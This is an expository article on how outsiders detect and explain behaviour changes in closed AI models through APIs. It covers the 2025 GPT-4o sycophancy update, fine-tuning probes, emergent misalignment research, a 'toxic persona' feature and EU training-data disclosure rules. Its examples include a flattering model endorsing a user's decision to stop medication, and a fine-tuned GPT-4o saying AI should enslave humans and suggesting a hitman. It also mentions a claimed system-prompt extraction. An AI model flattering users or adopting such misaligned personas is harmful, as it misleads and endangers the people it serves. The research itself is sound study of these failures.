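The method has two main weaknesses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that on smaller models it detected quantisation less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is no better than the false alarm rate. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, so a positive result may mean only that the developer changed how it serves the model. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a related method, the rank-based uniformity test, compares an API's replies with the probabilities from a reference model on the tester's own computer. Outsiders therefore cannot use it on closed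 models.

The distance between two sets of replies is also a weak indicator of whether a change matters. When Gao and colleagues compared the services on programming problems, differences in accuracy were only moderately related to the distances. If a model started opening every reply with "Certainly", all the later words would shift by one position, which could produce a large distance.

### Watching an API continuously

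An outsider who finds a difference between two snapshots taken six months apart learns only that the model changed at some point in those six months. Finding the day it changed requires frequent tests, which have become much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", ask for one token and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, the researchers average several readings and run a shuffling test like the one above.

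This method detected small, deliberate changes to five open models with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Testing every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 API services for more than four months and found several dozen likely changes. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities.

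Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. At temperature $T$, the setting that controls randomness, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their logits. If the logits are equal, the model picks each token equally often. Now suppose an update moves them apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio jumps to about 22,000 and the model practically always picks the same one. If the logits had been one unit apart to begin with, the same update would have had no visible effect.

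The method therefore looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely. It sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, keeps those that produce different tokens, and later checks whether those prompts still do so. For most of the commercial APIs in the study, it found enough of these prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. The test costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only a model's text.

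Neither method is designed to identify the cause of a change, and many causes have nothing to do with training. In 2025 xAI blamed three incidents with its Grok chatbot on altered system prompts. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's responses worse for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Hidden prompts and routing can also trigger an alarm when the model's parameters have not changed.

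After a monitor shows when a model changed, an outsider still has to find out what changed. Reading a few hundred replies from each version will suggest many differences, some of them due to chance. It is sounder to look for differences in half of the replies and test the most interesting ones on the other half. Comparing individual answers can also reveal changes that an average hides. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4's score on a US medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

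### The flattering GPT-4o

The best-documented case of sudden flattery is an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates:

- On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.
- Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
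- On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- On Tuesday 29 April it announced that it was withdrawing the update.
- On Friday 2 May it published the longer explanation from which these dates come.

Users noticed the change within days. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick" and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user reported that, after an hour, ChatGPT was insisting that the user was a messenger from God. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* adds that the chatbot reassured people who said they had harmed animals. CNN (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the update after users shared such examples.

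These examples were strong evidence that the model's behaviour had changed, and of when. They were less useful for measuring the change, because people post the most outrageous replies rather than a fair sample. Public tests for sycophancy already existed, so an outsider could have run one on the updated model over the weekend and again after the rollback. Outsiders could also see that the behaviour broke OpenAI's own published rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the rules include an entire section against sycophancy.

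Outsiders could also examine at least part of the system prompt. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing it. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". ChatGPT ran the updated model with a corrected prompt for a few hours between Sunday night and the rollback. An outsider who had sampled its responses before, during and after those hours could have estimated how much of the flattery came from the prompt. OpenAI says only that the correction reduced "much of the negative impact".

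Everything known about the training came from OpenAI. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it reported that the update had combined several changes, including some intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

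OpenAI also explained that it had released the model because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had tested the changes separately and found them beneficial, but it had not tested for sycophancy, so it could not tell from those results which changes made the model flatter people. To find out, it could have trained eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three changes it named (including none of them), and measured the flattery in each.

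Even then, there might be no single cause. Suppose the assistant flatters people in 10% of replies with none of the three changes, 15% with any two and 50% with all three. Removing any one change lowers the rate by 35 percentage points, so each seems to account for most of the 40-point rise. An outsider who can compare only the old and new versions sees only the total rise. Release notes that list the changes would suggest possible causes, but OpenAI admits that its notes for this update did not say enough.

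Outsiders also could not check OpenAI's explanation, which was the company's own account rather than a result they could reproduce. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its corrections and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. The explanation is still credible, because the company had little reason to invent an account in which it overruled its own testers, and rewarding approval could plausibly produce flattery.

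### Following the goblins from version to version

OpenAI's investigation of ChatGPT's goblin habit, published a year later, gives much better evidence of a link between a habit and a reward, because it includes measurements that the account of the flattery lacks. The goblin case also shows how comparing versions could have misled outsiders.

OpenAI first noticed GPT-5.1's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins after launching the model in November 2025, when users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few of these mentions asked colleagues to include both words in a check of the model's verbal tics. Mentions of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, and mentions of "goblin" had risen more. An outsider with enough saved replies could have counted the words and dated the rise, though OpenAI thinks the habit may have started earlier.

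GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in mentions of the creatures. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. An outsider following these counts might reasonably have concluded that the Nerdy personality had little to do with the goblins.

That conclusion would have been wrong. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so removing the personality from the product did not remove its effects from the next model. Users may see changes in a different order from the one in which the developer made them in training, and only the developer's records show the training order.

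### When the old version disappears

All of these comparisons require something to compare the new version with. AI as Normal Technology noted that in 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. OpenAI has kept some later models for longer, including GPT-5 for about 16 months, but once a model is retired, outsiders can no longer ask it new questions. The flattering version of GPT-4o was available for less than a week.

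Saved replies can partly make up for this. Gao and colleagues sampled one provider, Anyscale, before it closed its service in August 2024, and published a million replies from five models. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and GPT-4's answers, which let others dispute their conclusions using the same evidence.

The value of such an archive depends on what its owner asked the model. Someone could count mentions of goblins years later in ten thousand replies to ordinary requests, but not in ten thousand answers about prime numbers. If nobody had asked the café assistant about doubtful business plans before its update, an outsider could measure how much the new version flatters people but couldn't tell whether the old one did the same. Outsiders also can't use saved replies for experiments that require running the old model again, such as removing its system prompt or training it further.

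## What does fine-tuning a closed model through its API show?

An outsider can experiment on a closed model by fine-tuning it through its API, instead of waiting for the developer to update it. In the café case, the outsider could train copies of the model on flattering conversations and see whether they start to praise doubtful business plans. This kind of experiment, called a fine-tuning probe, can show that a type of data can produce a behaviour in that model, but not that the developer used such data.

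### How to run a probe

1. Choose a kind of data that might cause the behaviour, such as conversations in which an assistant gushes over users' poems.
2. Build a matched control set with the same poems and replies of the same length, but with candid criticism instead of praise.
3. Train several copies of the model on each set, using the same settings and different random seeds.
4. Test the original model and all the copies on prompts unlike the training data. A copy that praises new poems has only learned its lesson, whereas a copy that also praises bad business plans has picked up a broader habit.
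5. Vary the dose by replacing some of the flattering replies with candid ones, keeping the total number the same.

The control set matters because almost any further training changes a model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 checkpoints from two models and two datasets, and reports that safety scores depended on the dataset's content, even when the dataset was general-purpose. Scores also differed between copies trained identically except for the random seed.

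An outsider therefore needs several training runs, and collecting more replies from one run is a poor substitute. If $m$ runs each give $n$ replies, the standard error of the average flattery rate is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mn}}$$

where $p$ is the flattery rate and $\sigma$ is how much the true rate varies from run to run. With three runs, 500 replies from each, a rate of 45% and a $\sigma$ of 7 percentage points, the standard error is 4.2 points. Collecting ten times as many replies lowers it only to 4.1, but spreading the original 1,500 replies over 12 runs lowers it to 2.4.

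### Training GPT-4o on insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known result of this kind in February 2025 and later published it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer was code with a security vulnerability, given without comment or explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

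They then asked it eight questions unrelated to security, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. It told one user that AI should enslave humans, and when another said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, GPT-4o itself graded the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers counted answers that scored below 30 as misaligned and left out those that made little sense.

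Betley and colleagues used two controls that bear on the cause. Copies trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did copies trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. They suggest that the effect depends on the intention the assistant appears to have when it gives the answer. Someone who knew only that a dataset contained "code with security flaws" could not have predicted whether training on it would cause this misalignment.

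The effect also appeared in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though more weakly than in OpenAI's large models. With this model, the researchers could save a copy every ten training steps. The copies trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code began to differ first in the security of the code they wrote and then, after about 40 steps, in misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained the version of this model that had only been pretrained. It answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside a programming task. The model trained on insecure code gave many misaligned answers, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a developer's post-training. The exact rate is less reliable, because a script that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

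### How widely the effect appears

Other teams have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. They have also produced it in open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, from law to car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not.

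The size of the effect varies between models. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code produced misaligned answers about half the time in GPT-4.1 and almost never in GPT-4o mini. An outsider who tested only GPT-4o mini would have concluded that the data was harmless.

How much misalignment researchers find also depends on the test. Betley and colleagues found more when they asked for answers as Python code, even in models that had seemed unaffected. They also trained models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Prompts unlike the training data show how far a behaviour spreads, but a test should also include some prompts that resemble the training data in format, or it may miss the behaviour.

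Most of these experiments used data written by language models. When Wang and colleagues used wrong answers written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. There is therefore weaker evidence that the mixed, human-made data a developer might collect from its users would cause broad misalignment.

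*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict this result. Probes are worth running because even experts can't reliably tell what a dataset will do by reading it, and because some traits pass between models through data that look unrelated to those traits.

### Possible and actual causes

Write $M$ for the model that the API offers for training, $D$ for the suspect data, $C$ for the control data and $Y$ for the resulting rate of the behaviour. A successful probe shows that

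$$Y(M \to D) > Y(M \to C)$$

In words, training this model on the suspect data produces more of the behaviour than training it on the control data. Attributing the behaviour of the released model to such data requires a different comparison:

$$Y(H) > Y(H \setminus D')$$

Here $H$ is the developer's actual training and $D'$ is any data of the suspect kind in that training. If there was none, the two sides are equal, however large the effect in the probe.

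US courts make a similar distinction in cases about toxic chemicals. A worker with leukaemia has to show that the chemical can cause leukaemia and that it caused their own illness. A fine-tuning probe provides only the first kind of evidence.

Even if the developer did use such data, it may not have caused the behaviour. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, without anyone having to write misaligned examples. The same broad behaviour can therefore come from example answers or from a reward, and showing that one can produce it does not rule out the other.

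The order of training also matters. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%. A developer's later training could likewise remove the effect of an earlier dataset. An outsider's data always comes last, so a probe may overstate the effect the same data had in the middle of the developer's training.

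A probe also starts from a model that already has tendencies. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and already sometimes gave vulnerable users dangerous advice. It did so more often after fine-tuning on harmless human-written data. An outsider who saw only the increase might blame the harmless data for a tendency that was already there. If the API offered only the updated café assistant for training, an outsider could make the same mistake about flattery.

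A probe that fails can be more informative than one that succeeds. The outsider in the café case favoured a reward for approval over a flattering instruction set by 5 to 3, assuming that each had a 0.9 probability of producing flattery. A successful probe of the instruction set would support that assumption and leave the ratio unchanged. If several well-designed probes produced no flattery about business plans, the outsider might lower the probability for the instruction set to 0.3, which would make the ratio 5 to 1 in favour of the reward. Before lowering the probability, the outsider would have to consider whether the dose was too small or the API had limited the training.

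### The flattering assistant at different doses

The outsider could train the café assistant on 6,000 conversations about poems, varying the share of replies that flatter the poet. This table shows invented results for three runs at each share.

| Share of flattering replies | Flattery about new poems | Flattery about business plans | Range across runs, business plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15% | 10% | Not applicable |
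| 0% (all candid) | 4% | 6% | 5–8% |
| 10% | 22% | 8% | 5–12% |
| 25% | 51% | 17% | 9–26% |
| 50% | 76% | 33% | 24–43% |
| 100% | 94% | 47% | 38–55% |

These results would be good evidence that fine-tuning on praise for poems can make this model flatter people about business. The rate of flattery rises with the dose, and at the two highest doses every run is far above the control. At 10%, the ranges overlap, so the outsider can't tell whether there was any effect.

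The candid replies also reduced flattery from its original 10% to 6%. The 41-point difference between the bottom row and the control therefore combines the effect of praise with the opposite effect of criticism. A third set of conversations, in which the assistant only summarises each poem, would help separate these effects.

We can't use the table to infer the developer's training data from the deployed assistant's behaviour. If the assistant flatters people in 33% of replies, half of the developer's examples need not have been flattering. The developer trained on a different amount of data, in a different order, and perhaps with a reward that would have had the same effect without any flattering examples.

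The share of bad data needed to cause misalignment can also differ widely between subjects. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. They kept the total at 6,000 examples in both cases, and warn that smaller shares of bad data can affect a model in other settings.

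The outsider could also test a reward, for instance by using Google's reinforcement learning service to reward Gemini 3.5 Flash for warm replies to poems and then asking it about business plans. This would show how a reward for warmth affects Gemini, but not whether the café company had used one.

### What the API hides

According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, customers can choose the training data, the method, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and a multiplier for the learning rate. The training runs on OpenAI's computers, where outsiders can't check several things that affect the result.

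A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its API picks the starting checkpoint by name, such as the GPT-4.1 snapshot from April 2025. An outsider has to trust that training starts from the same parameters that answer ordinary requests under that name.

**The optimiser** is the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. OpenAI does not list it among the hyperparameters for supervised training, so an outsider can't match it to the one used in the developer's own training.

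**Which weights change.** Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, and its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says it uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says only that the data updates the model's weights, not which ones. Emergent misalignment appears even when researchers train very few parameters, but other behaviours might need more extensive training. If so, researchers could wrongly conclude from a probe that the data has no effect.

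**Data filtering.** Microsoft screens fine-tuning data and rejects a job if it finds too much harmful content. OpenAI's filter is hard to predict. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that OpenAI's fine-tuning service refused a dataset even though its public moderation tool had approved almost all of it.

OpenAI also tests each finished model in 13 safety categories, including illicit instructions, violence and advice that breaks its policies. If too many answers in a category fail, the customer can't use the model. This could lead an outsider probing emergent misalignment to underestimate the effect, because OpenAI might block the most affected copies. Flattery is not among the categories, so this problem would be less likely to affect a probe of the café assistant.

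The checks can change between runs. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum thread, a customer reports that repeating a job with the same data, settings and seed produced a model that failed tests the earlier one had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Training the suspect and control copies in the same week is safer than comparing new results with a months-old control.

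OpenAI keeps checkpoints from the last three passes through a customer's data, which an outsider could use to see how the flattery grew. It also lets customers further train a model they have already fine-tuned, so an outsider could train a copy on flattery and then on candid replies to find out how easily later training removes the flattery.

### Which closed models outsiders can still train

Even a well-designed probe depends on the developer offering a suitable model. In October 2026 the choice was small, and shrinking at OpenAI:

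| Service | Closed models | Who can start training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini; GPT-4.1 nano until 23 October | Existing customers who have recently used a fine-tuned model, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Customers who were already fine-tuning these models by the end of March 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | Customers, until Microsoft retires each model |
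| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5, by reinforcement learning | Customers with access to a restricted service |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by reinforcement learning | Customers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Customers |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the dates for OpenAI's own service. For Microsoft's service, davevoutila (2026) promised in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that GPT-4o training would continue until at least the end of September, so it could now end at any time. In May 2026, Microsoft still listed the GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning. It also announced its GPT-5 service that month as "gated", meaning not open to everyone.

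To repeat the insecure code experiment on GPT-4o today, a researcher would therefore need to have been a Microsoft customer since the spring. The version Microsoft offers dates from August 2024, eight months before the update that made GPT-4o flatter people. Training it on flattering data could show that this earlier version was susceptible to such training, but outsiders cannot fine-tune the flattering version itself.

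Customers can't fine-tune GPT-6 Astra, so an outsider interested in it could fine-tune GPT-4.1 as a stand-in. But the large differences between GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 give little confidence that the result would apply to GPT-6 Astra.

### What OpenAI could see inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues had access to GPT-4o's internal activity, so they could study what fine-tuning had changed before it showed in the answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of components, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm. The search had four steps:

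1. They gave the same 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and measured how much the activity of each of 2.1 million features had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increases.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it became misaligned. For the ten with the strongest effects, they also checked that weakening the feature in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.
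4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most.

The third step adds a multiple of the feature's direction, $d$, to the model's internal activity, $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The evidence is causal because Wang and colleagues changed the feature directly, then observed the behaviour change.

The most powerful of the ten features was active in quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. On their account, training on wrong answers strengthens a malicious character because that character makes those answers more likely, and the model then takes on the character's other behaviour too. Results from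 the reasoning models gave this some support. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

An outsider with API access could have measured the misalignment but could not have found the toxic persona feature, which would have been especially useful at low doses of bad data. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. In the invented table, a developer with a similar feature for flattery might have detected a change at the 10% dose, where the outsider could see none.

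A model's internal activity could also help narrow down the cause. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. A developer could compare the pattern in a released model with the patterns that candidate datasets produce. This would still be indirect evidence, and Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour.

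Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found signs that the starting model also affects the result of fine-tuning. They could use the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Earlier training may therefore partly explain a behaviour, even when a later dataset brings it out.

Wang and colleagues had an easier task than someone investigating a real assistant. They knew which behaviour to look for, had chosen the data that caused it, and compared models separated by one short round of training. A developer's full post-training is longer and changes much more at once. If it produced a model that flattered users, OpenAI could use the features to pick a dataset that might have caused it and then repeat the relevant training without that dataset, but outsiders can do neither through the API.

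## What must developers publish about training data, and have they done so?

An outsider who runs a fine-tuning probe has to guess what kinds of data the developer used. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish some of this information in "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks. The provider is usually the company that developed the model. The duty covers any such model offered in the EU, including open models and those from companies based elsewhere.

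According to Recital 107, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", listing the main data collections and describing the rest in words. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) turned this into a form that providers must use. The Commission published it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began.

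### What goes into the summary

The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment (the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as its developer wants). Providers need not report documents that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them. The Commission accepts that such documents may strongly influence what a model writes, and lets providers describe them voluntarily.

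| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, plus a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data scraped from websites | The crawlers (programs that collect web pages), their purpose and behaviour, the dates of collection, the types of site and the top 10% of domain names |
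| User data | Whether the provider trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it, including models that gave feedback during reinforcement learning |
| Other sources | A description in words, covering such things as data labelled by people and human feedback |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text, used in training. A provider can therefore have at most 33 large text datasets, and a provider that used a hundred public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them.

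Developers have to report the total amount of data only as one of three ranges. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A developer that trained on 2 billion tokens would tick the same box as one that trained on 9 trillion. The European Commission does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources either. A developer that trained on user conversations has to disclose that it did, but not whether they made up a tenth of the text or a thousandth.

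The rule on websites caused confusion from the start. Providers must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that it was unclear how to measure size and whether to rank sites separately for each type of content or all together. Suppose a crawler collects text from 900,000 sites and video from 100,000 others. Video files are much larger, so a single ranking by file size could produce a list of only video sites. Separate rankings would name 90,000 text sites and 10,000 video sites. The template calls for a list that is representative across types of content, but does not explain how to make one.

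Even a list that fully complied with the rule would omit nine out of ten sites. The European Federation of Journalists criticised the rule for these omissions because its members want to know whether a developer took their work. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightsholders who ask about an unlisted site.

### Why the Commission did not require more

Under Recital 107, the European Commission should take account of trade secrets. The Commission explains that it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. It chose to protect commercially sensitive information about where data came from and exactly how providers select it and train their models. The disclosure requirements are lightest for licensed data because the rightsholders already know about their own contracts.

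Copyright is the most prominent purpose of the summary, but the Commission lists several others. The summary should help people use their data protection rights, and help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its training data was. It should also help users and companies find out how developers have used their data and models. Academics should be able to use it to "critically evaluate the implications and limitations" of a particular model, along with the risks and harms associated with its data. Tracing flattery to a dataset would fit that description well, although the template was not designed around such work.

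More than 430 organisations and individuals responded to the first consultation, and 111 later commented on the template itself. The think tank Open Future, which had proposed its own version, welcomed the coverage of every training stage in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, but objected that the Commission had replaced precise figures for the size and composition of datasets with broad ranges. Researchers at Stanford University make a more general criticism in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). They compare such rules to nutrition labels on food and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

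### Deadlines and penalties

Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish a summary no later than the day they release a model in the EU. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the required information about their training data. They may leave out information that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they explain why. GPT-4o is one of these models, and OpenAI is due to retire it about seven months before the deadline.

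A provider that trains a model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would change the summary significantly. Minor additions of data could therefore go unreported for months, far longer than the flattering version of GPT-4o lasted.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and can demand corrections. But the European Commission says it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. Outsiders can't reliably check this either, given the problems with membership inference, so they largely have to trust the provider's account.

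### The first six months

In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released GPT-5, Gemini 3 and a new family of Mistral models without meaningful summaries of their training data. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro mentioned broad categories of training data, such as synthetic data, but this was far less than the template requires.

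The following month, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported on a systematic search for published summaries. The researchers looked first for summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

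The researchers did find four summaries from other organisations: Hugging Face (for SmolLM3-3B), the Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus), the Polish project SpeakLeash (Bielik v3) and Bria AI (Bria 3.2). They also assessed a fifth document, which Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model. It resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act. Microsoft was not yet obliged to publish a summary for Phi-4 because it had released the model before August 2025.

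*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) argues that if small teams could produce a good summary, well-funded companies should be able to do the same. This is right about the work involved, but a developer that trained only on open or licensed data has less to fear from describing it than one facing copyright lawsuits. The small teams' success therefore doesn't show that the large companies could disclose their data without legal risk.

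### How the researchers grade a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether the links work. Each answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. The overall score is a weighted percentage:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for question $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, from 1 to 25. Both sums leave out questions that don't apply. If a section had only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a provider that answered only the first would score 96%. The researchers chose the weights according to how much they thought each piece of information mattered.

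They calculate this score twice, once for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and once for usefulness (whether people can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it). The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the researchers work, converts the scores into grades in its *Methodology*. An A+ requires at least 95%, an A 90%, a B+ 80%, a B 75%, a C+ 60%, a C 50%, a D+ 40% and a D 25%, and anything lower is an F.

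In January Apertus had the highest scores, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 had the lowest, with 33% and 25%.

A provider can get a good grade without revealing much about its data, because the grade measures how well it completed the template. Bria AI, for example, scored 87% and 95% after reporting that it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Conversely, a summary could meet the legal minimum and still lose marks, because the researchers treat optional fields as compulsory. They generally assume that the information is true unless the document contradicts itself.

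One researcher graded each summary and another checked the result. They recorded no disagreements, but checking someone else's grades is a weaker test than grading the documents independently. The grades are best read as a careful outside opinion on the documents' quality. Only the AI Office and the courts can decide whether a provider has broken the law.

### What changed when enforcement began

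AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office gained its powers. They included summaries from companies that had published none in January, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Most got a C for transparency and a lower grade for usefulness. Some were hard to find; OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

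The most serious omission was the list of websites. The lab reports that no provider had named the sites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Confusion over how to calculate the top 10% is a poor excuse for publishing no list, though it might explain a strange one. The lab also mentions a Euractiv report, published the same day, headlined "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures".

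The AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries on 2 December 2026. The researchers had graded 64 of them. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Provider | Weights | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | Open | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | Open | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | Open | B+ | B+ |
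| Gemma 4 | Google | Open | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Open | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Open | D | F |
| Adobe Firefly | Adobe | Closed | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Closed | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Closed | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Closed | C | D+ |
| Midjourney's image and video models | Midjourney | Closed | D | D+ |

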